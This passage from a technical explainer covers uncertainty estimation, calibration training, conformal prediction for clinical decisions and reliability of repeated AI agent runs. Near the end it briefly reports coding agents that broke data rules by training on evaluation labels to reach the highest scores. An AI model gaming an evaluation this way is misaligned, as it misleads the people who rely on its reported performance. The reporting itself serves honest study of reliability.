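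Ou and colleagues also found that the larger model in each family gave lower uncertainty estimates. They take this as a sign that larger models are better calibrated, but lower uncertainty alone doesn't show that. A larger model that is right more often should be less uncertain, but it is better calibrated only if its uncertainty matches its error rate more closely.

### Several valid answers and unclear questions

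Most of these methods assume that a question has one correct answer. If it has $N$ equally good answers and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each has probability $1/N$, and the uncertainty computed from sequence probability is $\log N$. Sampling methods have the same problem. A model asked ten times for an example of a desert animal may name ten different animals, all correct. The semantic entropy is then 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

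Unclear questions can cause the opposite error. If a question doesn't specify which person or year it is about, the model may interpret it the same way every time and give the same answer. The uncertainty then looks low, even though the question leaves open what the user meant.

Goloburda and colleagues measured both effects with 539 sets of three related questions. They began with questions that have several correct answers, used GPT-5 to rewrite them, and had people check the results. In each set, one version has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third lacks a detail needed to answer it, and the researchers counted a reply as correct only if the model asked for clarification. They tested 16 methods on five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. The table gives the average prediction–rejection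 ratio for six of the methods.

| Method | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
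| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |

Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with the similarity between sampled answers, was the best method when only one answer was valid. In the other three settings, it did worse than both sequence probability and semantic entropy. All 16 methods did worse when questions were unclear or had several valid answers. The performance of stated confidence fell the most on questions with several answers, but this depended on the model. The method remained competitive when used with GPT-4.1, but its performance dropped sharply with Llama-3.3-70B. On unclear questions, it was the best method for both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B, so some models can express doubt about a question even when their answers to it agree.

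The models almost never asked for clarification. With Gemma-3-12B, the uncertainty estimates for unclear questions were typically lower than those for ordinary questions that the model got wrong. A system that refers its most uncertain answers would therefore tend to answer unclear questions without referring them.

These results also cast doubt on the ranking by Ou and colleagues. Deg did worse than sequence probability even on questions with one valid answer, and semantic entropy was barely better than sequence probability in any column, although it requires sampling several answers. The models here were larger than most of those in the other study and the questions were all factual, which may explain the difference. A team with access to token probabilities should at least test sequence probability on its own questions before sampling ten answers to each.

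Other researchers report an even steeper decline. According to Goloburda and colleagues, *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2026) shows that uncertainty methods can fall to nearly random performance when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and gives a theoretical explanation. The two coins described earlier illustrate the underlying difficulty. A model that knows two correct answers and a model that is guessing between two possible answers can have identical output probabilities, so no score computed only from those probabilities can distinguish them.

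The remedy for uncertainty depends on its cause. If the model lacks knowledge, it should look up the answer or refer the case. If several answers are valid, it can give any of them, and if the question is unclear, it should ask what the user meant. A single uncertainty score does not indicate which remedy applies. In a high-risk system, designers can avoid much of the problem by asking questions with only one correct answer. For example, "Which dose does this letter give for this drug?" suits these methods far better than "Suggest a suitable dose."

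Goloburda and colleagues tested only question answering and left out reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. How uncertainty builds up over many steps is a separate problem.

### Errors that the model makes every time

Drawing more samples does not reveal an error that the model makes every time, as with letter D in the earlier example. For ten identical wrong answers, semantic entropy and Deg are 0 and EigV is 1, their lowest possible values.

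Some methods vary the wording of the prompt as well as the random draws, then compare the answers. This can reveal an answer that depends on phrasing. It does not help when the error is in the source document or when the model learned the same false claim from many texts. Detecting these errors requires information that the model's answers do not contain. A search of a trusted database, a rule that rejects impossible doses, a different model as judge, or a probe trained on similar errors can each supply some of it. Each of these checks can also fail, so the team has to measure how many consistent errors it catches.

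A tester can measure how common such errors are by sampling ten answers to each question in a test set, selecting the questions on which all ten agree, and calculating the share of those questions that were answered wrongly. This is the error rate that remains even if the system refers every question with any disagreement. If it exceeds the level the decision rule allows, sampling alone cannot make the system safe enough.

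### Training for calibrated confidence

A developer who can retrain a model can teach it to state better probabilities. Ou and colleagues describe one such method, SaySelf, in which the developer samples several chains of reasoning for each question and summarises where they conflict. The model then learns from these summaries to state its confidence and explain its doubts. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. This stage rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident errors. The training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the model gives both an answer and a confidence in one run.

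Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then earns at least as much as an admission of ignorance, and the stated confidence has no effect on the reward. In 2025, researchers proposed subtracting a Brier penalty. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

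$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

For an answer with a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, meaning the model states the true probability that its answer is correct. With $p = 0.6$, a stated confidence of 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while a stated confidence of 1 gives only 0.20. At $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so choosing the answer most likely to be correct also raises the expected reward.

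Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss would cause a similar problem. An answer with a 0.5 probability of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.5 would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

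Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They report that it substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of task used in training and on others, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The mathematical guarantee that honest confidence earns the best reward covers only the questions used in training. Those questions also need answers that software can check, which suits mathematics better than medical advice. A hospital would still have to test the stated confidence on its own cases.

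There is little evidence yet on the calibration of models released in 2026. The two comparisons in this section used models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small. A test of five newer models by She and colleagues measured discrimination rather than calibration. The quality of stated confidence varies so much between models that a good result on one is weak evidence about its successor. A team that changes models should therefore repeat its tests before it relies on the old threshold.

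## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction provides a limited guarantee about the next case, which a threshold that worked on old cases does not. It turns a model's scores into a prediction set, a list of answers or a range of numbers that contains the true answer at a rate the developer chooses in advance. This rate is called the coverage. If the permitted error rate, $\alpha$, is 0.1, the coverage is at least 90%.

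The guaranteed error rate holds even for a bad model, but the prediction sets are larger. According to *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026), the guarantee depends on how the new case relates to the calibration cases, not on whether the model is correct.

### Split conformal prediction

The practical version of the method, split conformal prediction, needs no retraining. Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into four conditions.

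1. The developer holds out $n = 199$ labelled scans that played no part in training.
2. For each scan, the software computes a score for how badly the model fits the true answer. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true condition.
3. The software sorts the scores and takes the $k$th smallest as the cut-off, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $200 \times 0.9 = 180$.
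4. For a new scan, the software scores every condition as if it were the true one, and returns all those that score no higher than the cut-off.

If the 180th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every condition with a probability of at least 0.15. A scan with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 gets a set of one condition, and a scan with 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 gets a set of three.

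For a numerical output, the score can be the size of the error. If the 180th smallest error in predicting the length of an operation is 25 minutes, every new prediction gets a range of 25 minutes on either side. Dividing each error by the model's predicted standard deviation makes the range wider for harder cases. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies the procedure to predicted radiation doses in cancer treatment. A developer can also use most of the scores from the previous two sections.

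The $n+1$ in the formula accounts for the new case. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the formula selects the 91st. The correction also sets a minimum sample size. Coverage of 99.5% requires at least 199 calibration cases, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. With fewer cases, the procedure has to return every possible answer.

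### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the 199 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. A random sample from one stream of patients meets this condition.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the standard argument. The score of the new case's true answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 among the 200 scores. The probability that it ranks 180th or lower is therefore 180/200. In that event it is no higher than the 180th smallest calibration score, so the true answer is in the set:

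$$P(\text{true answer in set}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, it exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$.

The argument fails if the model trained on the calibration cases, because it would then fit them better than new ones. The new score would tend to rank too high.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) points out that sample size determines how stable the coverage is. With 199 cases and no ties, 95% of calibration samples will give an installed system coverage of between about 86% and 94%. With 1,999 cases, the range narrows to between about 89% and 91%.

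### What the guarantee leaves out

A coverage of 90% over all patients can hide a much lower figure for some of them. Suppose that a tenth of patients belong to a group for which the coverage is 60%, while it is 93.3% for everyone else:

| | Patients | True answer in set | True answer missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 840 | 60 | 93.3% |
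| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The guarantee holds even though a tenth of the patients suffer 40% of the errors. It also doesn't limit the error rate for an individual patient. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) note in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that no finite sample can guarantee the chosen coverage for every possible input.

The same problem arises when a hospital uses the size of the set to decide which cases to refer. Suppose 700 of 1,000 scans get a set with one condition and 300 get a set with all four possible conditions. The larger sets always include the right answer, so all 100 errors allowed by 90% coverage can fall on the other 700 scans. If the software acts alone on those 700 and refers the rest, it can be wrong on about 14% of the scans it handles, not 10%. A team that plans to act on single-answer sets should measure the error rate of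 those sets separately.

Distribution shift breaks the exchangeability that the proof relies on. If the group with 60% coverage grew from a tenth of the patients to half, overall coverage would fall to 77%, even if coverage within each group stayed the same.

Changing a language model's settings can have a similar effect even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets, changing the temperature or the quantization (storing the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory) after calibration. These changes altered the scores, so tests that kept the settings fixed substantially overstated the system's reliability. A hospital should calibrate again whenever its supplier compresses the model or changes its settings.

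The guarantee also does not limit the size of the sets. Software that always returned all four conditions would have perfect coverage but would not help a doctor narrow the diagnosis, so a coverage figure means little without the average set size.

### Repairs and what they assume

**Group-wise calibration** computes a separate cut-off for each group, so that the coverage guarantee holds within each group. The developer must name the groups in advance and have enough cases from each. If a tenth of the 199 calibration cases, about 20, come from one group, its cut-off is the 19th smallest score. In 95% of calibration samples, the coverage achieved by this cut-off will be between about 75% and 99%, so the guarantee for a small group is weak in practice. Patients can also belong to several groups, for example by age and by sex. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) handles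 overlapping groups with a regression that predicts a cut-off for each case.

**Weighting** adapts the cut-off to a new mix of cases. If a group makes up a tenth of the calibration cases but half of the patients at a new hospital, each of its scores gets a weight of 5, and every other score gets about 0.56. The software then finds the cut-off below which 90% of the total weight lies, with an allowance for the new case. This assumes that only the mix has changed, so the same kind of scan still has the same chance of showing each condition. The developer must also know the weights or estimate them well. Weighting can't account for a kind of patient who never appears in the calibration data.

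**Online adjustment** changes the permitted error rate after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses. The method does not assume exchangeability, but it requires the true answer soon after each prediction, so it suits a forecast of tomorrow's bed occupancy better than a diagnosis that takes months to confirm. It controls only the long-run average error rate, so many sets may miss just after a sudden change.

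A mild departure from exchangeability may weaken the guarantee only slightly. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) derives a coverage of at least $1 - \alpha - \eta$ for the unmodified procedure, where $\eta$ is a small allowance for the departure. Applying this bound still requires justifying a value for $\eta$.

### Bounding an expected loss

Coverage treats every miss alike, but a radiology report that omits one of ten findings does less harm than one that omits all ten. Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2022, limits the average of a loss that can take values in between. Suppose that the loss is the share of true findings that a report omits, and that the software lists every finding whose probability is above a threshold $\lambda$. The developer chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

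$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le \alpha$$

$L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration case $i$, and $B$ is the largest possible loss, here 1. Adding $B$ assumes that the new case has the largest possible loss. With 199 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the calibration losses can total at most 19. If every loss is either 0 or 1, this allows 19 misses and 180 hits, which again gives the 180th smallest score.

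The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable and that the loss never rises as the threshold loosens. An average omission rate of 10% could still mean one report in ten omits everything.

Learn Then Test, a related method from 2021, can set several thresholds at once and doesn't need the loss to move in only one direction as a threshold rises. For each combination of thresholds, it uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the expected loss exceeds a limit $\epsilon$. It keeps only the combinations for which it can reject that hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. The limit then holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration sample. This is a stronger guarantee for the particular system that a hospital installs, so it requires more evidence. With 199 cases, a limit of 10% and $\delta = 0.05$, a single combination may make at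 most 12 errors, rather than 19. If no combination passes, the method returns none.

### Sets of sampled answers

Split conformal prediction scores every possible answer, which is impossible when the answer is free text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling instead:

1. The language model generates an answer.
2. The software discards the answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise, it adds the answer.
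3. The software estimates how likely the set is to contain an acceptable answer. It stops if this estimate is high enough or if it has used up its allowance of samples, and otherwise returns to step 1.

The procedure uses Learn Then Test to jointly set three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, the set then contains an acceptable answer in at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of cases. In Quach and colleagues' radiology example, a report is acceptable if its findings match those of an expert radiologist.

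In tests on question answering, summaries and radiology reports, the method reached many of the target coverage levels within a limited number of samples. Some targets are impossible to reach because the model can fail to produce an acceptable answer in any of its samples, for example by getting a drug dose wrong every time. If this happens for 15% of questions, no choice of thresholds can bring the error rate down to 10%.

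A set of reports also leaves the doctor to decide which one is right. Quach and colleagues partly address this by marking individual phrases or sentences that are likely to be correct, and they provide a separate guarantee for these.

### Removing unsupported claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single answer, made less specific until it is likely to be correct. The method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold.

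To set the threshold, people first check each claim in the calibration answers against a trusted reference and mark whether it is supported. Suppose one answer has four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the one at 0.6 is unsupported. Any threshold above 0.6 removes that claim, but also removes the true claim at 0.4. For each of 199 calibration answers, the software finds the lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim. It then applies the 180th smallest of these thresholds to new answers. By the same ranking argument, at least 90% of new answers will contain no unsupported claims.

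Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4. The share of fully supported answers rose from 30% to 80% on biographies (FActScore), from 78% to 93% on factual questions (NaturalQuestions), and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems (MATH). The method kept most of the claims. Even with these large gains, one biography in five contained an unsupported claim.

An empty answer counts as correct under this guarantee, so the share of claims kept matters as much as the error rate. Deleting a true claim can also do harm. Suppose an answer gives the usual dose of a drug and then adds that patients with kidney disease need half as much. If the software deletes the second claim, the remaining answer is fully supported but dangerous for those patients.

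Reasoning poses another difficulty because each step depends on earlier ones. Mohri and Hashimoto check each claim separately against the reference, so the software can delete a step but keep the conclusion it justified. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining steps also form a coherent argument.

Later tests found that the guarantee can fail when the calibration data and the new claims come from different sources. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims written by open models. The share of fully supported answers could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high.

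### Choosing an action from a set

A doctor has to choose a treatment even when the set contains several conditions. Kiyani and colleagues recommend comparing the worst outcome each action could have across the conditions in the set. Their chest X-ray experiment used the values in the table below, where 10 is the best outcome. They made the table with help from an AI system, so it is only illustrative.

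| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| *Worst case if the set is pneumonia or COVID-19* | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

For a set $C$ and a utility $u(a,y)$, the value of action $a$ when the truth is $y$, the max-min rule is

$$a(C) = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{y \in C}\ u(a,y)$$

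If the set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the rule selects more tests, which have a worst-case value of 7. The outcome is at least as good as the worst-case value whenever the set contains the true condition, so on average over patients, this guarantee holds at least as often as the set contains the true condition. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for $\alpha$ below 0.5, no other rule gives a better guarantee to someone who knows only the set and its coverage.

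This cautious aim differs from that of Chow's rule, which minimises the average loss. Simeone (2026) explains in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that choosing the action with the best average result requires probabilities, while a set is enough to choose one whose result can be relied on with high probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise notes that a set contains no numerical assessment of risk. If pneumonia has a probability of 0.94 and COVID-19 has 0.06, antibiotics score 9.6 points on average and more tests score 7.1. The max-min rule still selects more tests if both conditions are in the set, giving up 2.5 points on average to protect against the less likely condition.

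In the experiment, acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average value but led to no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The method of Kiyani and colleagues, which designs the sets for use with the max-min rule, reduced this share to below 10% at $\alpha = 0.02$ and lowered the average value by less than 5%. With the values above, no action has the highest average value only when the probability of a normal scan is above one half, so the classifier must have rated most of the COVID-19 scans as probably normal. A more accurate classifier would have made fewer of these errors for the max-min rule to correct.

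The max-min rule ignores everything outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that a rare miss can be catastrophic. They work with losses, where lower is better, and minimise

$$\ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha \max\bigl(0,\ \ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a)\bigr)$$

where $\ell_{\text{in}}$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ are the worst losses inside and outside the set. In one of their tests, no action costs 0 for a healthy patient but up to 100 for a sick one, while more tests cost 6 for a healthy patient and at most 3 for a sick one. If the set contains only "normal", the max-min rule always selects no action. The corrected rule compares $100\alpha$ with 6, so it selects no action at $\alpha = 0.05$ and more tests at $\alpha = 0.10$.

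The two rules gave nearly identical results on the same standard conformal sets with the original, milder losses. When Wang and Dobriban multiplied the loss for severe errors by ten, the max-min method of Kiyani and colleagues performed sharply worse as $\alpha$ grew, while Wang and Dobriban's method remained stable and almost eliminated the worst mistakes. Their derivation assumes that the coverage holds for every input, which conformal prediction does not guarantee, so the support for using their rule in practice comes from these experiments.

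An action can also be unsafe when the policy as a whole meets its target. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a risky operation whose failures are hidden in an average dominated by safer treatments. Its method guarantees coverage separately among the patients who receive each action. On the X-ray data with $\alpha = 0.05$, it was the only method tested that met the target for every action, and it reduced critical errors.

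The stronger guarantee raised the average set size only slightly, from 3.25 to 3.37 of the four conditions. Sets this large rule out less than one condition on average, so they can support a cautious choice of action but do little to narrow the diagnosis.

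## Repeated runs and agents that work in many steps

The estimates in the previous sections each describe a single output, but an agent works through a task in steps and may produce dozens of outputs before it finishes. It can also complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. A team can measure how often whole runs fail by repeating them, but it is much harder to tell partway through a run whether it will fail.

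### Intervals for a success rate

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested how often AI models could carry out an attack on a computer network. One model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint (saved version) of that model succeeded in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of the true success rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For $s$ successes in $n$ runs, with $\hat p = s/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

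$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the Wilson interval is $0.356 \pm 0.248$, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails when every run has the same result. After ten runs without a failure, it gives a failure rate of exactly zero, while the Wilson interval is 0 to 28%.

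The two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%, so the tests are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions had the same success rate and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% requires about 40 attempts with each version.

As with test sets, ruling out an error rate of $e$ takes about $3/e$ runs without a failure, so 300 clean runs are still consistent with a rate near 1%. A hospital that started 1,000 runs a day could therefore expect up to ten failures daily. The calculation assumes that the runs fail independently. If a tester makes all 300 in one afternoon, they share the same model version and database state, so a fault that appears only when the database is slow may affect none of them.

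### Repeats of one task and new tasks

Running one task 300 times shows how reliably the agent does that task. Running 300 different tasks once each shows how it does on that kind of work. Suppose a test has $T$ tasks with $K$ runs each. If the true success rate varies between tasks with variance $\sigma^2$, and $w$ is the average variance between runs of the same task, the variance of the measured average is

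$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T} + \frac{w}{TK}$$

Repeating tasks reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs of the same task. Take an agent that always completes half of its tasks and always fails the other half. With 300 different tasks, each run once, the standard error of its measured success rate is 2.9 percentage points. With 30 tasks, each run ten times, it is 9.1 points, because the repeats add no information. If the agent instead had a 50% chance of success on every task, both designs would give 2.9 points.

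Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported fault in real software. They collected 60,000 trajectories from twelve combinations of model, temperature and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). For each combination, the success rates of the best and worst passes over the 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

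One of these agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. If every task had been equally hard, the standard deviation would have been 2.1 points. The difference implies that the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 1.5 points to any estimate of the agent's success rate on new tasks of the same kind, and repeating the old tasks does not reduce it.

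### Extrapolating to rare failures

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, which is rarely practical for an agent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates from smaller tests instead. It estimates the probability that each test prompt will produce the harmful output, even if that output never appears in ordinary testing. It then uses the prompts with the highest probabilities to measure how the maximum rises as the number of prompts grows, and extends that trend to the number expected in use.

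The method assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested range and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. A new kind of request, or a user who deliberately looks for weaknesses, breaks the second assumption. Agents add another difficulty because their failures may depend on what a tool returns, which the prompt alone does not determine.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

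Two measures describe repeated runs of the same tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. A tester who runs one task $n$ times and sees $s$ successes can estimate both for that task, and then average each estimate over all the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

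Pass^k is the share of groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded, and pass@k is the share in which at least one did. Ten runs of one task contain 120 groups of three. If 7 of the runs succeeded, 35 groups contain only successes and one contains only failures, so pass^3 is $35/120$, or 0.29, and pass@3 is $1 - 1/120$, or 0.99. Pass@k suits work where someone can check the results and keep a good one, while pass^k suits work where every run takes effect, such as issuing refunds.

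Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a third measure, outcome consistency:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \text{average over tasks of } \bigl[1 - 4\hat p(1-\hat p)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Two invented agents with the same average success rate show how the measures differ:

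| Measure | Agent A always solves 7 tasks in 10 and never the others | Agent B solves every task 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Pass@3 | 70% | 97% |
| Pass^3 | 70% | 34% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

A team could give agent A the tasks it always solves and leave the rest to people. Agent B can fail on any task, so someone would have to check every run.

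Some real agents look more like agent B than their average scores suggest. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results from OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

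The researchers then tried to remove the variation. Setting the temperature to zero and making the arithmetic repeatable raised pass^3 from 0.125 to 0.180 for one small model and from 0.152 to 0.205 for another, but lowered it from 0.222 to 0.166 for a third. Clearer instructions helped all three larger models tested, raising pass^3 from 0.454 to 0.576 for the GPT-5 agent. Those instructions drew on the scoring script, so ordinary users could not always write them. The result still suggests that some apparent randomness comes from an agent choosing between reasonable readings of an unclear request, which a team can reduce without changing the model.

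### How many runs a comparison needs

Small differences between agents take many runs to detect. The power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) report in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, found that a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs to detect and a gain of 1 point takes about 36. A standard formula gives the same figures. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the gain, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the gain with

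$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each agent. With $\sigma = 1.5$, this is 8.8 runs for 2 points and 35.3 for 1 point. A run here means a pass over all 500 tasks, so detecting a one-point gain takes 18,000 trajectories per agent. A single pass with each agent, still the usual practice according to Bjarnason and colleagues, cannot support a claim about a gain this small.

A team with only one task faces more noise because it can't average over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107 in AUROC) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairing averages (0.0095). When they compared two pairings using three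 runs of each, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

Three runs were still enough to get a better program. Choosing the best of three, after excluding any that broke the data rules, raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single run. Of the 312 runs, 10 broke those rules, for instance by training on the labelled data meant for evaluation. These included the seven highest scores, so selecting by score alone would have favoured invalid runs. On flights from a later year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement, which repeated runs on the original year could not have revealed.

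### Reliability across fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues examined whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

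Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. After finishing, the agent rated its own confidence. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data that tools returned.

| Property | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Agreement of success or failure over five runs | Low for all models, with little improvement |
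| Calibration | Expected calibration error of the stated confidence | Noticeably better in recent models |
| Discrimination | AUROC of the stated confidence | Generally better on τ-bench, no clear gain on GAIA and worse for some of the newest models |
| Robustness to rewording | Accuracy with reworded instructions relative to the originals | Varied widely, with modest gains in the newest models |
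| Robustness to tool faults and format changes | Accuracy under each change relative to normal conditions | Near the maximum for most models |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation, as judged by a language model | Markedly better in recent models |

An overall score that averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score of the stated confidence rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The computing resources they used also varied, especially on GAIA, which made the cost of a run hard to predict.

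This uneven progress matters because referral needs discrimination as well as calibration. On GAIA, recent models' average confidence seems to have moved closer to their actual success rate, but their confidence scores don't seem to have become better at separating failures from successes.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. The formula may also partly explain the result, since a weak model that fails a task in all five runs gets a perfect consistency score. Scores are also slightly too high for all agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each task would average 0.2 over five runs, although its true consistency is 0. A buyer should therefore read outcome consistency alongside pass^k, which does not reward reliable failure.

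The results also may not generalise to other scaffolds, because each benchmark used only one. The τ-bench figures come from 130 ordinary runs per model, so an agent that succeeded 90% of the time would have only 13 failures for estimating discrimination. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved measured calibration for most agents, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

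The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their safety measure multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtracts the product from 1. An agent that violates a rule in 1% of its tasks, each time at the highest severity, would score 0.99. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

### From confidence in steps to confidence in a run

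Multiplying the confidences in a run's steps can give the wrong confidence for the whole run, because the result depends on whether the errors occur in the same runs. Suppose a task has two steps, each right in 90 of 100 runs, and both must be right. If the steps always fail together, 90 runs succeed. If they never fail in the same run, 20 runs contain an error and 80 succeed. Multiplying gives 81, which is the expected number of successes if the errors are independent.

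Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the general formula for two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes:

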